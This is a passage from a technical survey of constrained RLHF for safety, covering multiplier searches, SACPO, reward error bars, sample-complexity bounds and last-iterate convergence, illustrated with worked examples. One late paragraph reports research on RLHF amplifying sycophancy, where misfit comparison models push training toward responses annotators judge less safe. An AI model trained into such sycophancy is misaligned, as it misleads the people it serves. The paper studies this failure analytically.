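With $L=5$ and $R=3.19$, the theorem guarantees a violation of at most 0.16 after 100 steps and at most 0.01 after about 1,600. The actual run is much faster. The multiplier rises by 0.14 a step at first and reaches 0.96 after seven steps, when the violation is 0.18. After ten steps, the violation is about 0.0002, but the theorem's bound is 1.45, although no policy in the example can have a violation above 0.70. Part of the gap comes from not knowing $\lambda^*$. Using 1 instead of 3.19 for $R$ would lower the bound after 100 steps to 0.05. The rest of the gap comes from the proof using only an upper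 limit on the curvature, which doesn't account for how steeply the violation falls near $\lambda^*$.

Approaching from below also means the policy violates the safety constraint at every step, unless the unconstrained optimum was already safe. More steps make the violation small but never zero. Latham and Moharrami have a bisection variant that ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint.

Each step needs the exact expected safety of a Gibbs policy, a sum over all possible responses. Latham and Moharrami consider this feasible for a finite list of candidates but a substantial assumption for free text generation. Their experiment uses two candidates per prompt, taken from about 74,000 training comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They maximised safety subject to a floor on helpfulness, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Under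 the fitted rewards, the reference policy fell 0.24 below the floor. After 1,000 steps, the learned policy was 0.0006 below it on the training data and met it on the test data.

The theorem does not cover that run, which used a heuristic step size and averaged the multipliers instead of taking the last one. Even if it did, the guarantee would be very weak under the simplest upper bound on the curvature, the squared size of the fitted parameters divided by $\beta$. With Latham and Moharrami's values, this bound makes $LR/(T+1)$ about 4,500, though they note that the true curvature can be far smaller.

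### One-shot dualization

The formula for $D$ averages over responses from the reference policy, so evaluating it does not require a trained policy. Huang and colleagues therefore minimise $D$ over $\lambda$ before any training, using responses drawn once from the reference policy and scored for helpfulness and safety. The slope at any $\lambda$ is a weighted average of the safety scores, with weights proportional to $e^{(r+\lambda s)/\beta}$, minus the threshold. The same scores can therefore be reused for every multiplier and for other values of $\beta$ and $b$. They then train the language model once, on the reward $r+\lambda^* s$. The constrained DPO method of Liu, Sun and Zheng instead optimises a new policy each time it computes the slope.

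Their paper contains two versions of the method.

- MoCAN, the model-based version, needs a reward model and a safety model. After finding $\lambda^*$, it takes pairs of responses and draws an artificial winner for each pair from the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r+\lambda^* s$. It then runs DPO on these artificial preferences.
- PeCAN, the preference-based version, needs only human comparisons. It first trains one model by DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons. By the Gibbs formula, $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ recovers the helpfulness reward up to a shift that depends on the prompt, where $\pi_r$ is the helpfulness-trained model, and the same holds for safety. These shifts cancel because the constraint compares the new policy's safety with the reference policy's.

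Huang and colleagues prove that projected gradient descent on $D$, which resets any negative multiplier to zero, converges in two phases. A limited number of steps brings the multiplier near $\lambda^*$, and the error then shrinks by a constant factor per step. In the example, the multiplier gets close in about seven steps, after which the error shrinks by roughly 84% per step. This rate is better than $1/T$, but its constants depend on the curvature near $\lambda^*$, which is unknown until $\lambda^*$ is found, whereas the constants in Latham and Moharrami's bound can be computed in advance.

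The convergence theorem applies to the exact dual function, but in practice one minimises an estimate of it computed from samples. Huang and colleagues examined how many samples this takes, using Alpaca-7B as the reference policy. For reasonably large safety margins, the estimated multiplier stabilised with about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially for demanding margins, probably because small samples miss rare, very safe responses. A response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times has an 88% chance of being absent from 128 samples. The optimal policy may rely heavily on such responses, and when the sample lacks them, a larger multiplier appears necessary to reach the margin.

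They also checked the calculation's predictions against real training. For each of eight margins, they computed the multiplier from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, trained a model with it, and measured the improvement in safety. The predicted improvements were close to the measured ones, and the trained models nearly met the constraints. The same safety model supplied both the training signal and the measurement, so the experiment tests the optimisation but not whether people would find the responses safe. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which they attribute to inaccurate rewards recovered from the two DPO models.

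Another theorem covers learned reward and safety models. If their average errors on pairs of reference responses are $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_s$, the resulting policy has a performance gap of order $\varepsilon_r$ and a constraint violation of order $\varepsilon_s$. The theorem assumes that, under the learned safety model, some policy strictly satisfies the constraint and the true optimum $\pi^*$ also satisfies it.

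Du and colleagues raise the serious objection that the assumption about $\pi^*$ is hard to verify. When the constraint limits the optimum, $\pi^*$ meets it exactly, so the assumption fails if the learned model even slightly underestimates how much safer $\pi^*$ is than the reference policy. Suppose the example required safety 0.1 above the reference policy's. The optimal policy would then give A with probability 0.2 and meet the requirement exactly. If the learned safety difference between B and A is 0.99 instead of 1, the estimated improvement is 0.099 and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem still applies if the learned difference is 1.01.

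The assumption seems only to simplify the proof, though, since Latham and Moharrami do without it by adding a term to the gap bound equal to $R$ times the error in the fitted safety reward. Huang and colleagues offer no way to check the assumption. They acknowledge that reward and safety models are imperfect in practice, and leave making constrained alignment robust to such errors for future work.

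### How much an error in the multiplier costs

Any of these methods ends with some $\hat\lambda$ that differs from $\lambda^*$. In the example a small difference changes the policy a great deal.

| Multiplier | Probability of A | Expected safety | Violation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.700 | −0.640 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.460 | −0.438 |
| 0.99 | 0.344 | 0.656 | 0.044 | −0.043 |
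| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 1.10 | 0.055 | 0.945 | 0 | 0.255 |

If the multiplier is 10% too low, the policy gives the unsafe response three times in four, and if it is 10% too high, the policy loses most of the helpfulness that the constraint allows. The multiplier must be at least 0.998 to keep the violation below 0.01.

The dual function $D$ can be close to its minimum while the violation is still large. At $\lambda=0.9$, $D$ is 0.324, only 0.024 above its minimum, but the violation is 0.46. A search that stops once $D$ has almost stopped falling can therefore stop much too early, so it is better to monitor the slope.

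The curvature ceiling $L$ bounds the error in both directions. If $\hat\lambda$ is too low, the violation is at most $L(\lambda^*-\hat\lambda)$. If it is too high, there is no violation, and the performance gap is at most $\hat\lambda\,(S(\pi_{\hat\lambda})-b)$ because $\pi_{\hat\lambda}$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\hat\lambda$. When $\lambda^*$ is positive, this gap is at most $\hat\lambda L(\hat\lambda-\lambda^*)$. The violation is therefore at most 0.50 for $\hat\lambda=0.9$, and the gap is at most 0.55 for $\hat\lambda=1.1$.

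Since $L$ is proportional to $1/\beta$, a weaker KL penalty makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal multiplier in the example would still be 1, but a multiplier of 0.9 would cause a violation of only 0.044. The example is also close to the worst case, since the curvature at the optimum is 4.2 and its upper bound is 5. In a large set of prompts, many would have one response that dominates at any multiplier near $\lambda^*$, and those prompts would add almost nothing to the average variance.

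### Stepwise alignment

Wachi and colleagues avoid training on a combined reward altogether. Their method, SACPO (Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization), trains the model for helpfulness and then trains the result for safety. It relies on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(r+\lambda s)/\beta} \;=\; \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}\big)\; e^{s/(\beta/\lambda)}.$$

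After rescaling, the bracket is the Gibbs policy for helpfulness alone. The remaining factor is what a second round of training would apply with that policy as its reference, $s$ as its reward and $\beta/\lambda$ as its penalty weight. When $\lambda=\lambda^*$, the two rounds produce exactly $\pi^*$, and training for safety first gives the same policy. This identity holds for the KL penalty but fails for other measures of distance between policies.

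Splitting the training lets each step use its own prompts and algorithm, for example DPO for comparisons or Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) for single responses labelled as good or bad. It also makes it possible to start from a public model already trained for helpfulness. In tests with Alpaca-7B, Wachi and colleagues got better results than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety, as judged by GPT-4, when they used DPO for the safety step. KTO worked much less well for that step.

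The order of the steps sometimes mattered too, contrary to the theory. Wachi and colleagues suspect the cause is limits of the network or of the DPO optimisation. In the two-response example, training for helpfulness alone reduces the probability of B from 0.7 to about five in a billion, and the safety step must then multiply its odds by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, to restore them. The algebra is exact, but a real network may not keep such small probabilities accurately.

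SACPO takes the multiplier as an input, and its theoretical bounds depend on how good that input is. They contain the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{\beta}\big(\text{reward errors} + B\,|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda|\big)\Big),$$

where $B$ limits the size of the reward parameters. With exact rewards, the bound on the performance gap becomes

$$\hat\lambda B\, e^{2B|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda|/\beta} + B\,|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda| - \lambda^* b.$$

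In the example $B=1$, and a multiplier of 1.1 gives a bound of about 59, although the true gap is 0.255 and no policy has a gap above 0.318. Even the exact multiplier gives a bound of 0.3 instead of zero. The curvature argument gave a bound of 0.55 for the same error of 0.1, so the exponential reflects the method of proof more than the problem. The violation bound applies only if the returned policy passes a safety check under the fitted safety reward. With exact rewards, a multiplier of 0.9 fails that check, so the theorem gives no violation bound in the case where the violation is large.

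Du and colleagues criticise SACPO for requiring prior knowledge of $\lambda^*$. They add that the difference between $\hat\lambda$ and $\lambda^*$ can be unbounded because the algorithm does not learn the multiplier. "Unbounded" is slightly too strong, since Wachi and colleagues restrict $\hat\lambda$ to values below their upper bound on $\lambda^*$. But that bound depends on the unknown optimum, and in the example it would still allow an exponential factor of $e^{40}$.

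Wachi and colleagues call the choice of $\lambda$ an unresolved issue. They chose not to adjust it during training because that would require optimising the policy repeatedly, with noisy measurements of its safety each time. Their practical alternative, P-SACPO, trains one model for helpfulness only and another with a deliberately high multiplier $\bar\lambda$, then averages the two networks' weights, giving the safer model a share $q$. Averaging the log-probabilities with the same shares would, after rescaling, give exactly the Gibbs policy for the multiplier $q\bar\lambda$, but averaging network weights only approximates this. P-SACPO worked well in their experiments with $q$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but as Du and colleagues point out, it has no theoretical guarantee.

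The algorithm of Du and colleagues needs only an upper bound on $\lambda^*$. This is a much weaker requirement, since $(D(0)-J(\bar\pi))/\xi$ provides such a bound when the rewards are known.

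## What preference data contribute to the bound

The multiplier searches above mostly use the true rewards. In practice, $r$ and $s$ are both fitted to a finite set of comparisons, so even a perfect search finds the best policy for slightly wrong rewards. To bound the effect, one puts an error bar on the fitted rewards and then works out how much errors of that size can change the performance gap and the constraint violation.

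### An error bar for the fitted rewards

The usual error bar goes back to a lemma that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They assume that the reward is linear in known features:

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ features describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ is a vector of $d$ unknown weights. For a language model, $\phi$ usually comes from a pretrained network with its last layer removed. If the feature vector has Euclidean norm at most 1 and the weight vector has norm at most $B$, every reward lies between $-B$ and $B$.

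The outcome of comparison $i$ depends on the weights only through the difference in features, $\Delta_i = \phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i')$. The covariance of these differences,

$$\Sigma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top,$$

records how much the compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. The lemma states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

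$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top \Sigma_N (\hat\theta-\theta)} \;\le\; \alpha_N, \qquad \alpha_N = \frac{C}{\gamma_B}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad \gamma_B = \frac{1}{2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. (If $\Sigma_N$ has no inverse, one adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, which adds a term to $\alpha_N$.)

The proof compares noise with curvature. At the true weights, the slope of the average log-likelihood is pure noise from the annotators' random choices, of size about $\sqrt{d/N}$. The log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least $\gamma_B\Sigma_N$, because the logistic curve is flattest at the largest possible reward difference, $2B$, where its slope is $\gamma_B$. The noise can therefore move the maximum by at most its size divided by this curvature. Zhu and colleagues' lemma has $e^{B}$ where the formula above has $e^{2B}$. The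 larger exponent, which Latham and Moharrami use, appears to be right, because two rewards between $-B$ and $B$ can differ by $2B$.

The error in the reward of any single response then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$|\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)| \;\le\; \alpha_N \sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top \Sigma_N^{-1} \phi(x,y)}.$$

The radius $\alpha_N$ is the same for every response and shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The square-root term measures coverage, so it is small for responses that vary in directions well represented in the comparisons and large for the rest.

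### A poorly covered response

Suppose that the model in the running example could also give a third response, C, and that the data consist of 990 comparisons of A with B and ten of C with B. Only differences matter, so we can measure the other two rewards relative to B, with $\phi(A)=(1,0)$, $\phi(B)=(0,0)$ and $\phi(C)=(0,1)$. Then

$$\Sigma_N = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

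and the coverage factor is about 1 for A and 10 for C. If both true differences from B are 1, the standard errors are about 0.07 for A and 0.7 for C.

Training amplifies such an error. With $\beta=0.05$, overestimating C's reward by 0.7 multiplies its odds against B by $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however many comparisons there are. In their example with four responses, the policy that always picks the highest fitted reward has an expected gap of at least 0.1 at every sample size. Their remedy is pessimism, which scores each policy by its lowest expected reward within the error bar. In the same example, the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Pessimism needs good coverage only of the responses the optimal policy would give, because it lowers the scores of policies that rely on poorly covered responses.

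Latham and Moharrami use the plain fit instead and assume that the comparisons cover every direction of feature space. Their error bars, $\varepsilon_r$ for helpfulness and $\varepsilon_s$ for safety, are the widest over all prompts and responses, so one badly covered response can loosen the whole bound. They also point out a hidden dependence on the number of features, $d$. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected covariance is at most $2/d$. The worst-case error bar then scales as $d/\sqrt N$, rather than the $\sqrt{d/N}$ one might expect from the formula for $\alpha_N$.

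Collecting comparisons during training could fill gaps in coverage, but the bounds on how many are needed can be large. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an upper bound on human queries that grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$ in the target error $\varepsilon$.

### Why helpfulness errors enter squared and safety errors do not

With fitted rewards, Latham and Moharrami's theorem for gradient descent on the dual becomes

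$$V(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon_s + \frac{LR}{T+1}, \qquad G(\hat\pi) \le \min\Big\{2\varepsilon_r,\; \frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{2\beta}\Big\} + R\,\varepsilon_s,$$

where $R$ is the ceiling on the multiplier and $L$ now bounds the curvature of the fitted dual function. The violation bound is easy to see. The search brings the fitted safety to within $LR/(T+1)$ of the threshold, and the fitted and true safety of any policy differ by at most $\varepsilon_s$.

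The gap takes more work. Let $e = r - \hat r$ be the error in the helpfulness reward, let $\hat S$ be expected safety under the fitted reward, and let $\lambda$ be the final multiplier. Since $\hat\pi$ is the Gibbs policy for $\hat r + \lambda\hat s$, its fitted Lagrangian exceeds that of $\pi^*$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$. Replacing fitted helpfulness with true helpfulness and rearranging gives

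$$G(\hat\pi) = \Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}e - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}e - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\Big] + \lambda\Big[\hat S(\hat\pi) - \hat S(\pi^*)\Big].$$

The helpfulness error appears only in the left bracket, which is at most $2\varepsilon_r$. But the average errors of two policies can differ only if the policies do, and the KL term charges for that difference. If the total variation distance between them is $t$, the average errors differ by at most $2\varepsilon_r t$, while Pinsker's inequality makes the charge at least $2\beta t^2$. So the bracket is at most

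$$2\varepsilon_r t - 2\beta t^2 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{2\beta},$$

with the maximum at $t = \varepsilon_r/(2\beta)$. (The paper gets the same constant from Hoeffding's lemma.) Geometrically, the optimal policy sits at the top of a smooth hill, where a small step in any direction costs almost nothing. The cap of $2\varepsilon_r$ takes over once $\varepsilon_r$ exceeds $4\beta$, which is 0.2 in the example.

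The right bracket contains the safety error. When $\lambda$ is positive, $\hat S(\hat\pi)$ is at most $b$, because the search approaches the threshold from below. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ truly meets the threshold, so $\hat S(\pi^*)$ is at least $b-\varepsilon_s$. The bracket is therefore at most $\varepsilon_s$, and the multiplier in front of it is at most $R$. Nothing offsets this term, because an error in $s$ shifts the constraint, which changes the optimal value at a rate of $\lambda^*$ per unit.

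Both error bars shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The helpfulness term in the gap therefore shrinks as $1/N$, while the safety term in the gap and the data term in the violation shrink as $1/\sqrt N$. With $R=3.19$, the computable ceiling from the example, and $\varepsilon_r=\varepsilon_s=0.02$, helpfulness errors contribute 0.004 to the gap bound and safety errors contribute 0.064. The safety term is larger whenever the error bars are equal and $R>2$, because the helpfulness term never exceeds $2\varepsilon_r$. Judging by this bound, annotators' time is better spent on safety comparisons.

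The quadratic effect appears in the earlier variant of the example with $\beta=2$ and $b=0.5$, where the constraint has no effect on the solution. Overstating $r(A)$ by 0.1 creates a gap of 0.0006, and doubling the error to 0.2 creates a gap of 0.0025, about four times as large.

In the main example, with $\beta=0.05$ and $b=0.7$, overstating $r(A)$ by 0.1 does no harm at all. The optimal multiplier rises from 1 to 1.1, which cancels the error, and the policy still gives A with probability 0.30. This is special to a case where the constraint alone fixes the policy. (It also depends on searching for the multiplier again. With $\lambda$ held at 1, the same error would raise the probability of A to 0.76.)

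The cancellation can fail with just two prompts. Suppose that two equally common prompts both look like the example, and the fitted reward overstates $r(A)$ by 0.1 on only one of them. A single multiplier can't correct both prompts. The learned policy gives A 49% of the time on the prompt with the error and 11% on the other, so average safety is still 0.7, but the extra KL penalty creates a gap of about 0.004. The theorem's bound on the gap here is 0.1. A sharper version in Latham and Moharrami's appendix, which uses the spread of the errors at each prompt instead of their maximum size, gives a bound of 0.0125.

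### What comparisons cannot identify

Some errors in $s$ remain however many comparisons annotators make. Adding 0.05 to the safety reward of both responses in the example changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot reveal the shift. But the learned constraint becomes $1-p+0.05 \ge 0.7$, which raises the maximum probability of A from 0.30 to 0.35.

The covariance shows the problem directly. Give the responses the features $\phi(A)=(1,0)$ and $\phi(B)=(1,1)$, as Zhu and colleagues do in a small example of their own. The first weight is then a shared offset, and the second is the difference between the responses. Every comparison cancels the shared coordinate, so

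$$\Sigma_N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The error bar for the difference is $\alpha_N$, but the error bar for the reward of either response is infinite.

Theorists remove the ambiguity by convention, but their conventions don't determine what value a developer should choose for $b$. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero. If each response has its own weight, this shifts the safety scores of A and B to −0.5 and 0.5. No policy can then reach a threshold of 0.7, and the equivalent threshold is 0.2. Latham and Moharrami assume that the feature differences span the whole space, which rules out a shared offset. The choice of features then sets the zero of the scale, and they note that the threshold must use the same scale.

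*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) applies the safety test from CLUCB to comparison data. CLUCB explores only when it can certify that its total reward will stay close to that of a trusted baseline. Comparisons can leave the overall level of reward uncertain forever, so the certificate may never tighten, and regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds. This can happen even when the baseline's rewards are known exactly.

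The absolute safety labels of Dai and colleagues are one way to estimate the offset. If such labels follow the logistic curve, with zero as the border between harmful and harmless, response A is equally likely to get either label. About 1,600 labels of A would then be enough to estimate the offset with a standard error of 0.05. The zero point still depends on what annotators consider harmful.

Another is Huang and colleagues' threshold relative to the reference policy. In the example, requiring the trained policy to be at least as safe as the reference policy gives $p \le 0.3$ under any offset. Deb and colleagues' own solution is similar. They score each item by its probability of beating the best available one, which depends only on differences, and require the running total to stay above a fixed fraction of the baseline's. But a relative requirement is a different constraint from an absolute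 one, as Latham and Moharrami point out, because a model can be much safer than its reference policy and still be unsafe.

### The size of the constants

A rate of $1/\sqrt N$ is of little use if its constant is very large, and the factor $1/\gamma_B$ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma_B$ is about 0.105. For rewards between −5 and 5, it is about 0.000045, because at a reward difference of 10 annotators would pick the worse response only once in about 22,000 comparisons, and nearly unanimous answers give little information about the size of the difference.

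Latham and Moharrami's appendix replaces the unspecified constant $C$ with explicit numbers, so we can calculate how many comparisons the bound requires. To estimate the safety difference between A and B to within 0.05, with $\delta=0.05$, the bound requires about 514,000 comparisons when $B=1$, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval of that width requires about 7,800. When $B=5$, the bound requires 2.8 trillion, but the ordinary interval still requires 7,800 because the true difference is still 1. The bound covers the largest differences that the assumptions permit, whether or not any pair in the data comes near them.

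The same appendix derives a refined radius whose leading term depends on $1/\sqrt{\gamma_B}$. This lowers the requirement to about 200 billion comparisons for $B=5$, but for $B=1$ the original radius is smaller. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove the exponential dependence for unconstrained RLHF by choosing what to compare during training, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow.

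### The PKU-SafeRLHF experiment

Latham and Moharrami tested these constants in practice with a two-candidate experiment on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, using helpfulness as the constrained reward. They described each prompt and response with 768 features from a sentence encoder and fitted both rewards to the 74,000 training pairs. They placed the helpfulness floor 70% of the way from the reference policy's fitted helpfulness to the highest attainable value.

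Training closed nearly all of the initial 0.239 shortfall from the floor of −0.647. It also raised fitted safety from −1.900 to −1.603, and safety on about 7,000 test pairs was almost the same.

These figures use the fitted rewards for both training and evaluation, so they show that the optimisation worked but leave out the term $\varepsilon_s$. The theorem should supply that term, but the longer of the two fitted weight vectors had a length of about 116, and $B$ must be at least that large to permit this fit. At $B=116$, the curvature constant $\gamma_B$ is about $10^{-101}$. With $\delta=0.05$ and all 768 dimensions in use, the certified radius is about $10^{100}$. The paper caps $\varepsilon_s$ at $2B$, or 232, the most that two rewards between −116 and 116 can differ. No policy could fall more than about 115 below the floor, so the resulting guarantee does not rule out any policy.

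The refined radius doesn't help. Its leading term is still above $10^{52}$, and its remainder, which contains $1/\gamma_B$, exceeds $10^{103}$ at this sample size, so the original radius is still smaller. Even without the exponential, with $\gamma_B$ at its largest possible value of 1/4, the certified error on each response would be at least 0.37, which is more than the whole initial shortfall of 0.239. Errors on individual responses can partly cancel in a policy's average, and Latham and Moharrami have a sharper certificate for averages, so a useful bound may be possible for data of this size, but it would need a much tighter limit on the reward differences.

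Besides using a heuristic step size and an averaged multiplier, the run dropped several other conditions of the theorem, and the paper acknowledges most of these omissions.

- The theory assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Three Alpaca models had generated these, and the reference probabilities came from Alpaca-7B's length-normalised scores for the two candidates.
- The fit penalised large weights, whereas the theorem covers a fit with a fixed limit on their length.
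- Nobody knows whether the annotators' true rewards are linear in the encoder's features.
- The helpfulness floor came from the fitted scores, with no outside standard of what is helpful enough.

A smaller simulation in the paper does measure the data error, because its true rewards are known. It has 100 prompts with ten responses each and weights of length 1. As the number of comparisons grew to 3,000, the gap and the violation both fell close to zero on average over five random seeds. With $\delta=0.05$, the certified radius at 3,000 comparisons would be at least 0.65, so the estimates seem to be much more accurate than the bound guarantees.

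### Whether better rates are possible

The constants may be loose, but lower bounds suggest that the rates are about right. Without a KL penalty or a constraint, Zhu and colleagues prove that every method has a gap of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ on some problem, even when the data cover the optimal policy well. With a KL penalty, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that reaching a small gap $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples, and they give a method that achieves this when coverage is good. This matches the $1/N$ rate of the helpfulness term. The faster rate applies only once $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $\beta$, so with a weaker penalty it begins at a smaller gap. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that, for methods that learn from a fixed set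 of comparisons, the worst-case KL divergence from the optimal policy is at least of order coverage divided by $N$, up to a ceiling that depends on $d$.

None of these results includes a constraint, but a small example suggests that the $1/\sqrt N$ rate is also unavoidable for safety errors. Suppose the trained policy must be safer than the reference policy by 0.1. If B is safer than A by 1, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.200. If the difference is 1.01, that probability is 0.201. A learner who can't tell the two cases apart has to risk either violating the constraint or a performance gap of about 0.0005. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 50,000 comparisons, and halving that error takes four times as many.

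Lower bounds for constrained problems are known for learners who observe rewards directly. For learning from a fixed dataset, *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that a learner with too little data must have either a large performance gap or a large constraint violation on some problem. The amount of data needed grows with the coverage coefficient and scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

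*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies learners who know the rewards but must learn how actions change the state. If the policy must meet the threshold with no violation, the number of samples must grow as $1/(\xi^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\xi$ is the slack. Latham and Moharrami's gap bound has the same dependence, because their ceiling $R$ is proportional to $1/\xi$. If small violations are acceptable, the learner needs no more samples, up to logarithmic factors, than for a problem without a constraint. A learner who tolerates small violations may therefore be able to avoid the factor $R$ in the preference bound.

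Comparisons can also make a constrained problem harder than direct rewards would. Deb and colleagues cite an earlier result of this kind for dueling bandits with a limited resource budget, where a learner repeatedly chooses pairs to compare. In that setting, no algorithm can guarantee low regret without further assumptions on the budget.

### When annotators do not follow the model

Everything so far assumes that some reward function reproduces the annotators' choices through the logistic curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case where none does, using four responses in two groups of two. The annotators favour one group on average, as measured by the log-odds of their choices between the groups, but the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits an unlimited number of comparisons gives that group the lower mean reward. If this happened with safety comparisons, training could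 raise the fitted safety by moving probability towards responses that annotators consider less safe. Collecting more comparisons would reduce the uncertainty in the fitted reward without correcting the ranking.

The loss is still limited if the fitted reward is close to the true reward by a suitable measure. For unconstrained RLHF, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the gap by the largest error in the reward difference between any two responses, if the policy class is rich enough. Latham and Moharrami's derivation also works for any reward model with a known error bound, including a neural network. That bound must include the error that more data can't remove, and the size of this error can't be determined from comparisons alone.

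## Guarantees for the final policy

Developers normally deploy the final policy from training, but most bounds for primal-dual methods do not apply to it. Liu and colleagues prove an average-iterate guarantee, which bounds the average over all the policies in a run, and Du and colleagues bound a policy drawn at random from the run. For an average-iterate guarantee to cover the deployed system, a developer would have to store every intermediate network and pick one at random for each conversation, because averaging the networks' weights does not average their behaviour. A last-iterate guarantee bounds the final policy. Latham and Moharrami's dual descent has one, but each of its steps needs the exact Gibbs policy for the current multiplier. Practical methods such as Safe RLHF change the policy only slightly between multiplier updates, and it is harder to prove which policy they end with.

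### A game in which the steps spiral outward

Without the KL penalty, the Lagrangian of the two-response example is

$$0.3 + (p-0.3)(1-\lambda).$$

Training chooses $p$ to raise this quantity and $\lambda$ to lower it. If we let $x = p-0.3$ and $y = 1-\lambda$ and ignore the limits on $p$ and $\lambda$, this is a bilinear game, in which one player picks $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither player can gain by changing their choice.

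Suppose both players take a gradient step of size $\alpha$ at the same moment:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives $x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\alpha^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$. The point circles the solution and moves further away at every step, however small $\alpha$ is.

The average of the points can still come close to the solution, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel. Adding up the updates shows that the average over $T$ steps lies at a distance of exactly

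$$\frac{\text{distance between the first and last points}}{\alpha T}$$

from the solution. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a start at distance 1, the last point after 100 steps is at distance 1.64 and the average is at 0.26. After 1,000 steps, the last point is at 145 and the average is at 1.44, so the average eventually diverges too. It approaches the solution only if the step size shrinks as the run gets longer. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt T$, the last point ends at a distance of about 1.65 and the average at no more than about $2.65/\sqrt T$.

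Li and colleagues write that simultaneous updates guarantee "only average convergence" in such games, but they omit this condition on the step size. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that both the points and their average diverge when the step size is constant.

The same proposition covers players who take turns, with the second responding to the first's new position. The points then stay within a bounded distance of the solution without converging to it, but their average converges to it at a rate of $1/T$. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners widely use alternating updates to train generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks with opposing objectives, although much of the theory analyses simultaneous updates. *On the O(1/T) Convergence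 of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) extends the $1/T$ rate to players who choose probabilities over actions, provided the solution gives every action a nonzero probability and the step size is small enough.

### Two results from constrained reinforcement learning

Proofs about the final policy came first from constrained reinforcement learning, where each action also affects the next state. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied methods that update the policy and the multiplier once per step, with the same constant step size. Most earlier proofs that gave a convergence rate covered averages or mixtures of policies, which can hide oscillation and constraint violations in the individual policies. Other proofs gave no rate, so the policies could oscillate for arbitrarily long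 before converging. A third group covered methods that update the policy in an inner loop before each multiplier update, which Ding and colleagues consider hard to tune.

Their first method is regularised. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian, both with weight $\tau$. One rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions, and the other, $\tau\lambda^2/2$, penalises large multipliers. The extra terms give the game a unique solution that attracts the updates, but this solution differs slightly from the true one. The multiplier now stops moving when expected safety is $b-\tau\lambda$, so in the two-response example a $\tau$ of 0.01 would leave a violation of about 0.01. To reach a given accuracy, one therefore has to reduce both $\tau$ and the step size. Assuming Slater's condition and exact evaluation of each policy, Ding and colleagues prove that

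$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad b - S(\pi_t) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{for all } t \text{ above order } \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{6}}\log^2\frac1\varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ and $S$ are discounted sums and there is no KL penalty. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes at least 64 times as many steps, compared with four times for an average-iterate rate of $1/\sqrt K$.

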